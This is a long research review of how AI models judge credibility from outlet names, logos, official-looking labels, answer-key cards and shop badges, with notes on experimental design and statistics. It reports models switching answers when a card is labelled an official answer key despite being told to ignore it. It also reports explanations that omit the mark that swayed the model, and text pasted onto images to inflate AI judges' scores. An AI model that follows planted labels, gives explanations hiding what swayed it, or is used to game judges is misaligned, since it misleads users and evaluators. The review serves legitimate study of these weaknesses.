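In one test, Mohammad and Younis gave models a misleading image with the name of an object that isn't in the picture pasted in, and a control with the name of one that is. Both images contain pasted text, so comparing them cancels out the effect of its presence. The researchers also used the score from 100 edited pictures per model to predict which models real handwritten stickers would mislead. Across nine models that they hadn't used to design the score, the rank correlation was 0.93. This is good evidence that artificial edits can reveal a weakness that matters in real photographs, at least for questions about whether an object is present.

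A model might also ignore poor sourcing because it can't recognise when sourcing is poor. Liao and Cao tested this by asking the model whether the articles in the same images cited specific named sources, records or figures. The sourcing changed the log-odds of a Yes by about 9.4 and the outlet changed them by less than 0.3, so the model could evidently tell the well-sourced and poorly sourced versions apart.

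Liao and Cao's result rules out a failure to read the page, but their conclusion that the model defers to the outlet even though it can read the evidence goes slightly too far. They asked directly about the feature that separates the two versions, and a model can spot named sources without having learned that they make an article more believable.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found the same gap between recognising a cue and using it in tests with written text. They showed models two sources that disagreed, one with a better record of accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both identified the better source at least 99.5% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two records, GPT-6 Sol's choices of which source to follow reversed completely, while Qwen3.8-27B's did not change. The researchers tested recognition and use in separate conversations, because naming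 the better source could have prompted a model to follow it.

A model may also apply its ratings of sources consistently when the ratings themselves are wrong. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how far sources shifted the models' judgments with how reliable those sources were. The correlation was only 0.09 with an outside measure of reliability, but 0.46 with the models' own ratings. An experimenter who doesn't ask for those ratings may mistake an error in them for an error in how the model weighs sources.

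### Three ways to record the answer

Log-odds are the most sensitive readout. They reveal a rise in the probability of "Yes" from 60% to 90%, even though "Yes" remains the most likely answer throughout, and they need only one run per image. But the experimenter must have access to the model's scores. *MORABLES* (2025) notes that OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o supplied them for the 20 most likely words, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 and several reasoning models did not supply them. The method also assumes that the answer comes first, but *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) points out that the first word may belong to a preliminary comment. A model that reasons at length before it answers needs a different readout.

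Free-form answers work with any model and are closer to ordinary use, but they have to be classified. Dessai used a second model to classify most of them, without telling it which label each image had carried, and a person checked a sample.

Such a judge makes errors of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it detects, and its specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a set of answers that people have labelled. The standard correction is then

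true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and labels 13.5% of answers as following the cue. The corrected rate is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions that corrected rates become unstable when the labelled set is small, and that the same correction may not suit every model being compared.

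The judge's errors can also distort comparisons between experimental conditions. If the judge's specificity drops to 90% only for answers about pages with a logo, and the true rate is 5% with or without one, the measured rate will be about 14% with the logo and 9% without. The apparent effect of the logo comes entirely from the judge's errors. Hiding the condition from the judge makes this less likely, though an answer that mentions the logo still reveals the condition.

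When a model's output is a number, researchers can calculate its reliance on a source without a judge. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures where the model's estimate falls between the consensus of several sources and the figure from one source of interest. If the consensus is 100, the single source's figure is 140 and the model's estimate is 130, the score is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100), or 0.75. A score of 0 means that the estimate matches the consensus, and 1 means that it matches the single source.

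Measuring an agent's choices comes even closer to what matters in practice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) let agents shop on a mock website where they shuffled the products and randomly assigned tags, prices and ratings. Because the tags were random, the researchers could use a statistical model to estimate how much each one changed a product's chance of being chosen. The shuffling is essential because AI models are often biased toward certain positions on a page.

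A model's stated preferences can differ from its choices. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve language models which news outlets they preferred, then had them choose between stories with the same content and different outlet names. The two rankings matched well for some models but not for others. GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between stories. Anyone who wants to know how an agent will pick articles should therefore test it on that task.

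### The question decides what the test measures

Liao and Cao asked "Is this a credible source?", and a masthead is more relevant to that question than to "Is this claim true?" An index of 1.79 would be more worrying if they had asked whether the claim was true.

Smaller changes in wording can also change a model's verdict. In *DialDefer*, Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues found that language models gave different verdicts on the same content depending on whether they were asked "Is this statement correct?" or "Is this speaker correct?" In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) measured an average change in performance of 9.24% when they turned a factual question into a judgment about a speaker.

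Liao and Cao tried five wordings, and the outlets' order was less stable than they suggest. Rankings from the questions about reliability and factual accuracy had rank correlations of 0.88 with the original ranking, compared with only 0.48 for the question about trust. Trusted outlets still tended to score higher, but an experimenter who wants to rank individual outlets should use several wordings and report the results for each.

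### Repeats, items and sample size

Models often give different answers to the same question, so experimenters repeat each trial. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this helps. With n items and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(V + S/K) / n

where V is the variation between items and S the random variation among answers to the same item. Suppose the items' chances of a Yes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. Four answers per item halve the variance, but even an unlimited number would remove only two thirds of it. Beyond a handful of repeats, new items are worth more.

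Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always give its most likely answer. If it did, a cue that raised the chance of a Yes from 55% to 95% would appear to have no effect.

Repeated answers to one item resemble one another, so an analyst who treats them as independent will report error bars that are too small. Resampling whole items corrects this. A computer draws items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, keeps every answer to each item drawn, and recalculates the effect. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the error bar. On one reading test in which many questions shared a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Liao and Cao's 96 images came from only six articles and eight outlets, so they hold less information than 96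 unrelated pages would.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a useful check by comparing two samples from the same model under the same conditions, where any difference is noise. Testing many cues also makes it easy to mistake noise for an effect. Five cues and seven models give 35 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two will look significant by chance unless the analyst corrects for the number of comparisons.

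How many items does a test need? Suppose a model endorses a false claim 5% of the time without a logo, and a researcher wants to detect a rise to 10%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, uses an approximation for two proportions that gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

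Detecting a modest effect can take 430 independent items in each condition, while detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would take fewer than 50. A small experiment can therefore find a large effect and easily miss a modest one.

Counterfactual pairs reduce the number of images needed, because each item serves as its own comparison. If adding the logo turned 5% of answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, about 150 pairs would be enough to detect the effect. If it turned 8% from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the net rise in wrong answers would be the same, but the test would need about 340 pairs. Testing whether a logo matters more when the sourcing is weak is harder, because it means estimating the difference between two effects. With independent images, detecting that difference takes four times as many images as detecting an average effect of the same size.

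### The cells a full test needs

The two-by-two design varies the outlet and the sourcing, but not whether the outlet really published the article or whether the article is true. A full test needs examples of every combination of these four factors.

| Item | Did the outlet publish it? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine mark on an accurate article | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine mark on a false article, such as one later retracted | Yes | No |
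| Forged mark on an accurate report | No | Yes |
| Forged mark on an invented story | No | No |

The researcher would ask both questions about each item, with strong and weak sourcing, and include versions without any mark as a baseline. A model that trusts all logos will fail on the retracted article and both forgeries. One that distrusts all logos will do well on invented stories but reject accurate articles, and a test made up only of forgeries would still give it a high score.

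A good forgery may match the genuine mark pixel for pixel, and then no model can tell them apart from the mark alone. A researcher can still check whether the model's confidence matches how often the mark is genuine. If half of the items with a certain outlet's logo are forged and nothing else distinguishes them, the model should estimate about a 50% chance that the outlet published any one of them.

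The genuine marks therefore need another version in which the model also receives proof of origin, such as the result of a signature check, separately from the image. Another set of forgeries should include a drawn imitation of that proof, such as the word "verified". A model that weighs the evidence correctly will become much more confident about the publisher after a real check, but hardly more confident after seeing the drawing. It will still reject the retracted article's claim when it has proof that the outlet published it.

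## Do models trust a news outlet's brand over the article's evidence?

Models often trust the brand over the evidence, at least when the question is about the source. Liao and Cao tested seven openly released vision-language models, and in five of them the outlet's name affected the credibility judgment more than the quality of the article's sourcing did. Experiments with written text suggest that a brand matters much less when a model estimates a number, and more when it chooses between two stories or two conflicting claims.

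### Eight outlets, by name and by logo

In their most detailed test, Liao and Cao placed eight outlets above the same six articles. They showed each outlet either as a written name or as its real logo with the written name hidden. These are Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average log-odds of calling the page a credible source:

| Outlet | Page style | Written name | Logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | Broadsheet | +6.32 | +4.76 |
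| Reuters | Broadsheet | +5.80 | +6.00 |
| *The Guardian* | Broadsheet | +4.42 | +4.63 |
| BBC | Broadsheet | +3.91 | +5.92 |
| *Daily Mail* | Tabloid | +1.48 | −0.12 |
| *Daily Mirror* | Tabloid | +1.06 | +0.94 |
| *The Sun* | Tabloid | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| *National Enquirer* | Tabloid | −4.59 | −1.08 |

Four of the eight outlets scored almost the same with their logo as with their name. The BBC scored 2 points higher with its logo. The *Enquirer*'s logo lowered its score far less than its name did, perhaps because the model recognises that logo less reliably. The scores span 10.9 points with names and 7.1 with logos.

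Liao and Cao conclude that the model can pick up an outlet's reputation from visual cues, separately from the written name. The logos clearly have an effect, but it may depend on the model reading the text in them. The BBC's logo consists of its three initials in blocks, and models read logos made of words almost perfectly. A cleaner test would use only logos that contain no letters.

### Agreement with professional ratings

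Liao and Cao compared the model's ranking of outlets by name with ratings of factual reporting from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources. The rank correlation was 0.88, but with only eight outlets, the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00.

Much of that agreement comes from separating the four highly rated outlets from the four tabloids. A ranking that put the highly rated outlets first but ordered each group at random would score 0.76 on average. The website rates *The Sun* the most factual of the tabloids, followed by the *Mirror*, the *Mail* and the *Enquirer*. The model put the first three in reverse order.

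Yang and Menczer (2023) got less favourable results in a much larger test, reported in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*. They gave nine language models from OpenAI, Meta and Google the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility rating between 0 and 1. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.79 on average, but with human experts' ratings at only 0.50. The models also rated left-leaning American outlets more favourably than the experts did.

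Models can therefore make the same mistake about an outlet, in which case asking a second model wouldn't reveal it. Yang and Menczer also found that models sometimes confused organisations. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org. A forger who registers a similar address could benefit from the same confusion. Each company's larger models were more likely than its smaller ones to decline to rate obscure sites, which is the right response when a model has no information about them.

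### Which cues outweigh the sourcing

Liao and Cao built a benchmark called CueTrust to see whether other cues work as well as an outlet's name. Each test combines a strong or weak version of one cue with a well-sourced or poorly sourced article.

| Cue | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet name | The four highly rated outlets | The four tabloids |
| Web address | nytimes.com | infowars.com |
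| Author | "By Bob Woodward" | "By a contributor" |
| Quoted authority | A named expert who had reviewed public records | An anonymous "person familiar with the matter" |
| Layout | Broadsheet page | Page in the style of X, with a verification badge |

The results are Source-Override Index values. A value above 1 means the cue affected the answer more than the sourcing did. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters, the numbers it learns in training.

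| Model | Outlet name | Web address | Author | Quoted authority | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 1.93 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
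| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The outlet's name outweighed the sourcing in five models, and the web address did so in four. The author and the quoted authority fell far short of outweighing it in every model. Liao and Cao infer that models respond specifically to which outlet published an article, however the page shows it, rather than to every sign of authority.

The first half of that conclusion has good support, but the form of the cue probably matters too. Liao and Cao tested web addresses with a single, extreme pair of sites. In a separate test with written names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave InfoWars −11.1, about 17 below *The New York Times*. If the sourcing had its usual effect of about 3.25 in the web address test, an index of 1.49 means the two addresses were only about 5 apart. The small text in an address bar seems to have much less influence than the same outlet's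 name in a masthead.

The evidence for the second half is weaker. Liao and Cao call the author, authority and layout tests "clean negative controls", but each used one contrast on six articles. That makes 24 images per model, too few to rule out a modest effect. The author test also used only one famous journalist, so its result may not apply to other authors.

Changing the quoted authority in one sentence had almost no effect on the models' answers. This is odd, because the well-sourced and poorly sourced articles differed in largely the same way throughout, and that difference had a large effect. The models may need more than one changed sentence to respond.

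The badge and the social media layout around it could have cancelled each other out, so the low index for layout doesn't show that models ignore badges. In other tests on the same Qwen model, when a page's layout contradicted a written label about its source, the answer followed a broadsheet layout in all 6 cases but a tabloid or social media layout in only 2 of 12. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a respectable layout can override a label.

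Each group of outlets also had its own page style, so part of the apparent effect of the outlet's name in LLaVA-OV-7B and InternVL3-2B could come from layout. In LLaVA-OV-7B, layout had a statistically significant effect and an index of 0.94, about the same as the index for the outlet's name. InternVL3-2B had a higher layout index, 1.12, but its layout effect wasn't significant, so the model probably responded little to the sourcing either.

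### Size, languages and real pages

Larger models separated the outlets more widely. In the InternVL3 family, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring outlets grew from 2.17 in the 2B model to 4.62 in the 8B and 12.89 in the 14B. But larger models tend to give more extreme scores in general. Training must also matter a great deal, because the gap was 10.90 in the 7B Qwen model and only 2.27 in the 7B LLaVA model.

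A model can show a wider gap without neglecting the evidence more. From the 8B to the 14B InternVL3 model, the index for the outlet's name fell from 1.64 to 1.34 while the gap almost tripled, which suggests the larger model also responded more strongly to the sourcing. In the Qwen family, the index fell from 3.44 to 1.79 as the models grew.

Liao and Cao also report that larger models rank the outlets in an order closer to a human one, but this finding is less convincing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B matches their human order perfectly, yet its ranking correlates at only 0.88 with the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, so the human order must come from a source other than those ratings. They also left Google's Gemma-3-4B out of the comparison, partly because it ranked the outlets in a scrambled order, and excluding a model because of its result makes any trend look cleaner.

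Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranks the outlets in nearly the same order in Spanish and Chinese. When Liao and Cao translated the articles and the question but kept the outlets' names in English, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.98 in both languages. The gap between the top and bottom outlets stayed at about 11 in Spanish but fell to 7.15 in Chinese. The model also clearly separated seven other outlets, including NPR, Al Jazeera and Breitbart, into a trusted and a distrusted group.

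Screenshots of seven of the original outlets' live websites also gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.96, so the pattern isn't limited to artificial pages. The screenshots don't show how much the brand contributes on a real page, because the headlines, photographs and advertising also differed. *The Sun* scored −3.56 on its real site and −0.66 when its brand appeared above the neutral articles, so the rest of the page may well have lowered its score.

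### A question about the source

Because Liao and Cao asked about the source, a careful reader might also give the outlet's name more weight than the sourcing of one article. How much more depends on how often good outlets publish poorly sourced articles and how many of the pages are forgeries. The experiment doesn't establish either.

The gap between the top and bottom outlets was 10.9 with the original question, but about 4.5 with questions about reliability or factual accuracy. With a reversed question, the gap was 3.5 and the rank correlation with the original order was only 0.52. Liao and Cao calculated the index only for the original question. It would stay the same under the other wordings if the effect of the sourcing shrank as much as the effect of the outlet, but nobody has checked whether it does.

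Liao and Cao interpret the model's behaviour as deference to the outlet because the model can recognise good sourcing when asked, and because an instruction to judge only the evidence removes most of the outlet's effect. Both findings are equally consistent with the model having treated the original question as one about the publisher. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to ask the model whether the article's claims are true.

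### When models must choose a story or believe a claim

Researchers have studied this question mostly with written text. Khan and colleagues had language models choose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each of 3,855 news events, using coverage collected by the site AllSides. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices substantially. When the researchers swapped the names between articles, the choices shifted again, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Larger models generally had stronger preferences.

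The swaps are good evidence that the name itself causes part of the preference, since the articles stayed the same. They don't show that the preference is irrational, and Khan and colleagues take no position on whether it is desirable. In some cases it looks sensible. For example, models picked a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine, but only 19% when it was computer vision.

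The form of the name also mattered. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Like the weaker effect of the address bar, this suggests that a model has to recognise an outlet before the outlet's reputation can affect its choice.

An invented outlet may also gain credibility with a model just by having a name that sounds like a newspaper's. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open language models two conflicting records about a fictional person, building or event. They attributed each record to a made-up source and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Because the sources didn't exist, the models can't have known how accurate they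 had been in the past.

Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. Academic titles had only a weak effect, which fits the small effects of authors and experts in CueTrust.

Schuster and colleagues made both records equally plausible, so the models had little except the source to judge by. Models rely on sources much less when they already have an estimate. For *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, a team at the University of Michigan asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio in a particular year. They then told the model that one of 132 real news sites had given a different figure and asked again. They ran almost 670,000 trials.

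The models changed their answers by about as much for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. A site's popularity influenced them roughly twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites. The models tested included GPT-5, so this weakness isn't limited to small models.

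Liao and Cao used a different task, which may explain why their finding looks like the opposite of this one. A model can rate one newspaper far above another and still give their claims about the same weight. The Germans who were asked about *Tagesschau* and an invented outlet showed a similar gap. The source influenced models more when two claims conflicted, as it did for people who saw two contradictory posts.

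A famous outlet's name can even make a model less likely to believe a claim. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether language models would accept claims from news reports, some of which were copies of one another. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when three identical copies came from one outlet, but 71% when the copies carried three different outlets' names, which made them look like independent confirmation. But when the names were Reuters, AP and BBC News, two other models became less willing to accept identical copies, with Gemini Pro accepting only 50%. Their caution is reasonable, since rival news organisations seldom write exactly the same words independently.

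An earlier study seems to show that models give little weight to signs of credibility. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web passages that supported opposite answers to a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and counted how often the models adopted each passage's answer. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone to a passage made no difference or made models slightly less likely to adopt its answer. Adding a line stating which question the passage addressed made them considerably more likely to do so.

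This doesn't contradict the work on outlets, because Wan and colleagues tested writing style and removed web addresses and visual features from the passages. The models they tested are also now old. They also found that models' ratings of how convincing a passage was barely correlated with how often the models' answers agreed with it, which is more troubling for CueTrust. Liao and Cao collected only credibility ratings, which may therefore be a poor guide to which sources a model's answers will follow.

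One of the text studies, *Label Over Logic?* (2026), directly compared people with recent commercial models. People judged the logic of comments that carried source labels, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same comments with the same instructions and rating scales. The labels biased the people more than the models. A newspaper's masthead might work differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that models are always more easily biased than people.

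### Chyrons and the leading models

No published experiment appears to have added a chyron to an otherwise identical image and measured how a model's trust changed. No one seems to have repeated the masthead test on the leading commercial models either. The largest model Liao and Cao tested has 14 billion parameters, and the trends they found between 2 and 14 billion are too uneven to extrapolate to much larger models.

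In *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence on chyrons. They used an image generator to make 600 fake items, 100 of which imitated news media, including television pictures with captions. They asked 15 vision-language models whether each image was AI-generated. On average, the models caught 27.5% of the news imitations. GPT-5.4 caught 11%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 30% and Claude Opus 4.6 52%.

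The models often cited layout as a reason to believe a fake was real. One Qwen model was 98% confident that a generated photograph of a Chinese television news broadcast was genuine, citing the screen glare, sharp text and background graphics. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations don't prove what caused the answer. News graphics also weren't the hardest fakes to spot. On average, the models caught 49.5% of fake certificates, receipts and similar items, but only 24.7% of fake charts, dashboards and similar displays.

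Yang and colleagues asked how an image was made, not whether its claim was true or which channel broadcast it. They also had no matching pictures without the captions. A test that separates the caption's effect from that of the channel's logo would need at least four versions of the same picture: one without a caption, one with a plain caption, one with a real channel's logo in the caption and one with an invented logo in the caption.

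## Do official labels, badges and document layout sway models?

Labels and badges can sway models strongly when they back a particular answer or product. General claims of authenticity and official-looking layouts have weaker, less consistent effects. In the clearest experiment, the prompt told three commercial models to ignore any card in the image that suggested an answer. They still abandoned their usual answer about 25% of the time when a card presented a different one as official, compared with about 5% when the same card had a neutral heading.

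### An official answer key

Dessai used a language model to help write 60 scenarios about practical trade-offs in 11 fields. Each had two short answers, and a reasonable person could defend either one, depending on their priorities.

Dessai first asked each model every question five times, in separate chats and without hints, to establish its usual answer. A question counted as stable for a model if the model supported the same answer at least four times. That left 53 questions for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 56 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 52 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Of these, 45 were stable for all three models.

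In the main test, the image showed the model's preferred answer filled in as a student's answer, and a card with the other answer. The card's heading called it an alternative answer, a peer review, a teacher review or the official answer key, and nothing else in the image changed. The prompt told the model to solve the question independently and ignore every annotation in the image, including all four kinds of card. Dessai ran each version three times for each model and question. These are the pooled results for the 45 shared questions:

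| What the image showed | Model gave the other answer | Change from the "alternative" card, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Student gives the preferred answer, no card | 2.2% | |
| Student gives the other answer, no card | 5.2% | |
| Card: alternative answer | 5.4% | |
| Card: peer review | 7.2% | +1.7 (−1.7 to +5.7) |
| Card: teacher review | 12.3% | +6.9 (+3.2 to +11.1) |
| Card: official answer key | 24.9% | +19.5 (+13.6 to +25.7) |

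The official key and the teacher's review had clear effects, while the peer review may have had none. The cards differed only in their headings, so the headings must have caused the difference. Compared with the neutral card, the official key multiplied the odds of the other answer by about 5.8 (a log-odds shift of 1.76), and the teacher's review multiplied them by about 2.5 (a shift of 0.90).

A model that switched answers failed to follow an instruction. It didn't make a factual error, since both answers were defensible. Without the instruction, switching could have been sensible, because an answer key is good evidence of what an examiner wants. But the instruction ruled out all the cards equally, and the models came much closer to following it when the card had a neutral heading.

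Dessai gave the same instruction in every trial, so the experiment doesn't show how much the instruction helped. The official key might have had a far larger effect without it.

The pooled figure also averages over large differences between the models. On the shared questions, Claude gave the official key's answer 34.8% of the time and Gemini 31.1%, but GPT only 8.9%. GPT still showed a statistically clear increase of 6.0 points (interval 1.8 to 11.9) on its own 56 questions. Flash-Lite and Haiku are their makers' lighter models, so the strongest models may behave differently.

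The choice of questions could bias the results in either direction. Dessai dropped questions on which a model's answers wavered, and labels would probably have swayed those answers more easily. But the remaining questions were matters of judgment, and labels might have less effect when an answer can be proved. Dessai also tried some questions with objectively correct answers on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wrong labels sometimes led these models to wrong answers despite the same kind of instruction, but Dessai didn't measure how often.

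### Questions with a right answer

Earlier experiments had shown that marks in an image can lead a model to a wrong answer. Lim and Lee (2024), in *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models*, turned multiple-choice questions into images and marked one option with a filled bubble and coloured text. On questions of general knowledge and mathematics, the mark made Gemini 1.5 Flash choose that option 30 to 45 percentage points more often, depending on the option's position in the list. The model's accuracy fell from 73% to between 50% and 62%.

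The same marks moved GPT-4o-mini by 11 to 24 points and an early Claude Haiku by 4 to 21, but had almost no effect on LLaVA. Lim and Lee describe LLaVA as resilient, though it may have missed what the marks meant, since it answered only about half of the questions correctly even without them.

Marks that mean much the same thing can affect a model very differently depending on their style. On questions about social situations, a light blue highlight in a page styled like a website moved Claude Haiku by 6 to 15 points. A filled bubble with a yellow highlight moved it by 42 to 65 points, and the model chose the third option whenever that option was marked.

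A model can't tell from a filled bubble who filled it in, so authority may have little to do with these results. GPT-4o-mini also became more likely to choose an option when Lim and Lee only doubled its font size, which suggests that part of the effect probably comes from the mark's prominence. Prominence can't explain why Dessai's cards had different effects, because they looked the same apart from their headings.

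Models that follow a visual mark often don't mention it when they explain their answers. In one test in *Beyond What They Say* (2026), a Qwen2.5-VL model received pictures of polygons with a misleading mark in the image and a misleading hint in the text, both pointing to the same wrong answer. The model gave that answer 49 times. Its explanation mentioned only the text hint in 35 of those cases and acknowledged the mark in eight.

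Claims of authority in plain text do affect models' answers, even on questions with right answers. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 language models questions in mathematics, law and medicine, followed by a line such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B". Wrong endorsements generally lowered accuracy more as the endorser's rank rose. An eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly with no endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did.

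A physician's endorsement of the right answer raised the model's accuracy by 38.1 points. Suppose physicians are right in a share q of cases. The average change in accuracy is then

38.1q − 35.6(1 − q)

which is positive whenever q is above about 48%. A real physician would probably do better than that on medical exam questions, so deferring would usually help this model. The danger lies in how easily anyone can type the words "board-certified physician".

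Mammen and colleagues read the answers directly from the models' scores, without letting the models reason first. Their results for reasoning models are therefore weak evidence of how those models behave in normal use.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) also use the term "authority bias", but for a different problem, in *Towards a Psychoanalytic Perspective on VLM Behaviour*. They showed models photographs with questions whose options were all wrong. They counted an answer as authority bias if the model picked an option, denied that the question contained a mistake, and still denied it after being told not to be sycophantic. The rate was 93% in the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model, 16% in the largest and 4% in GPT-4o, compared with 12.8% among 120 students.

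These results are weak evidence about labels and badges. The "authority" in the questions was the person asking, not an expert or institution. A model that misjudged an object's colour or position would also give the same answers as one that deferred to that person. Liu and colleagues suggest that a less capable image encoder can raise the rate, which fits this simpler explanation.

### A badge in a shop

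Shopping agents often choose between products when there is no single right answer, and many shops display badges to influence that choice. Allouah and colleagues measured how badges affect Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three models from 2025. Each model saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows and had to pick one that would suit a typical person. The researchers created 500 pages for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and assigned the tags "Overall Pick", "Sponsored" and "Only X Remaining" at random.

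They analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of how people choose among several options. It gives each product a score, U, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating, number of reviews and general appeal. The chance that the agent chooses product j is

exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. A tag adds a fixed amount, β, to its product's score. If the product's chance was p without the tag, its chance with the tag is

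p · e^β / (1 − p + p · e^β)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag had a β of 1.060, and e^1.060 is 2.89. A product with a 10% chance therefore rises to 0.289 / (0.9 + 0.289), or 24.3%. The table gives the same calculation for all three models, along with the increase in star rating that would have the same effect:

| Model | β for "Overall Pick" | A 10% chance becomes | Equivalent increase in rating |
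|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.060 | 24.3% | 0.22 stars |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 19.9% | 0.10 stars |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.897 | 42.6% | 0.35 stars |

A seller whose product gained the shop's endorsement tag could raise its price by 65% with GPT-4.1, 92% with Claude and 138% with Gemini before the product became less popular than it had been without the tag. The tag had the same effect as a small increase in star rating, about a tenth of a star for GPT-4.1, which shows how heavily these models weigh ratings.

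The "Sponsored" tag had the opposite effect, lowering a product's 10% chance of being chosen to about 8% or 9%. The "Only X Remaining" tag made no clear difference to Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini less likely to choose the product. If tags worked only by attracting attention, all three should have helped. The agents evidently responded to what the tags meant and treated an advertisement as less trustworthy than the shop's own pick.

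Whether it is reasonable for agents to give weight to an "Overall Pick" tag depends on how the shop awards it. Allouah and colleagues assigned the tag at random, so it carried no information about quality, but the agents had no way to know that. The tag could be useful evidence if the shop tests its products. If the shop instead picks products by their ratings and prices, which are already on the page, an agent that gives the tag extra weight counts the same evidence twice.

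When the researchers replaced the screenshots with a structured text list of the same products, the agents still strongly favoured "Overall Pick" and penalised "Sponsored", so these effects aren't specifically visual. Screenshots do add a risk, because a seller might draw a copy of the shop's tag inside a product photo. This experiment didn't include forged tags, so it doesn't show whether an agent would distinguish them from real ones.

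The exact figures probably don't apply to current models. A single update to Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a preview to the official release, switched its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top row. The wording of the task also matters, since a prompt that put price first considerably weakened the tag's effect.

### Claims of authenticity and official layouts

Some labels claim a special status for an image without favouring any particular answer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested one on models that score AI-generated pictures. The models had to rate from 0 to 5 how well each of 500 pictures matched the instruction behind it. The researchers wrote "Reference Image" on the pictures, which implies that they are a standard for judging others. In a separate test, they wrote the whole instruction on the picture. The table shows the lowest and highest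 change in average score across five categories of picture:

| Model | "Reference Image" | The full instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −1.7% to +6.0% | +4.0% to +7.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.3% to +5.8% | +3.0% to +10.9% |
| GPT-4o | −7.6% to −0.4% | +7.5% to +44.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2.1% to +0.8% | +9.6% to +13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −2.2% to +1.0% | +5.8% to +12.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +7.4% to +36.6% | +39.1% to +109.6% |
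| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | −0.3% to +4.8% | +4.2% to +37.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −1.8% to +7.3% | +4.8% to +43.9% |

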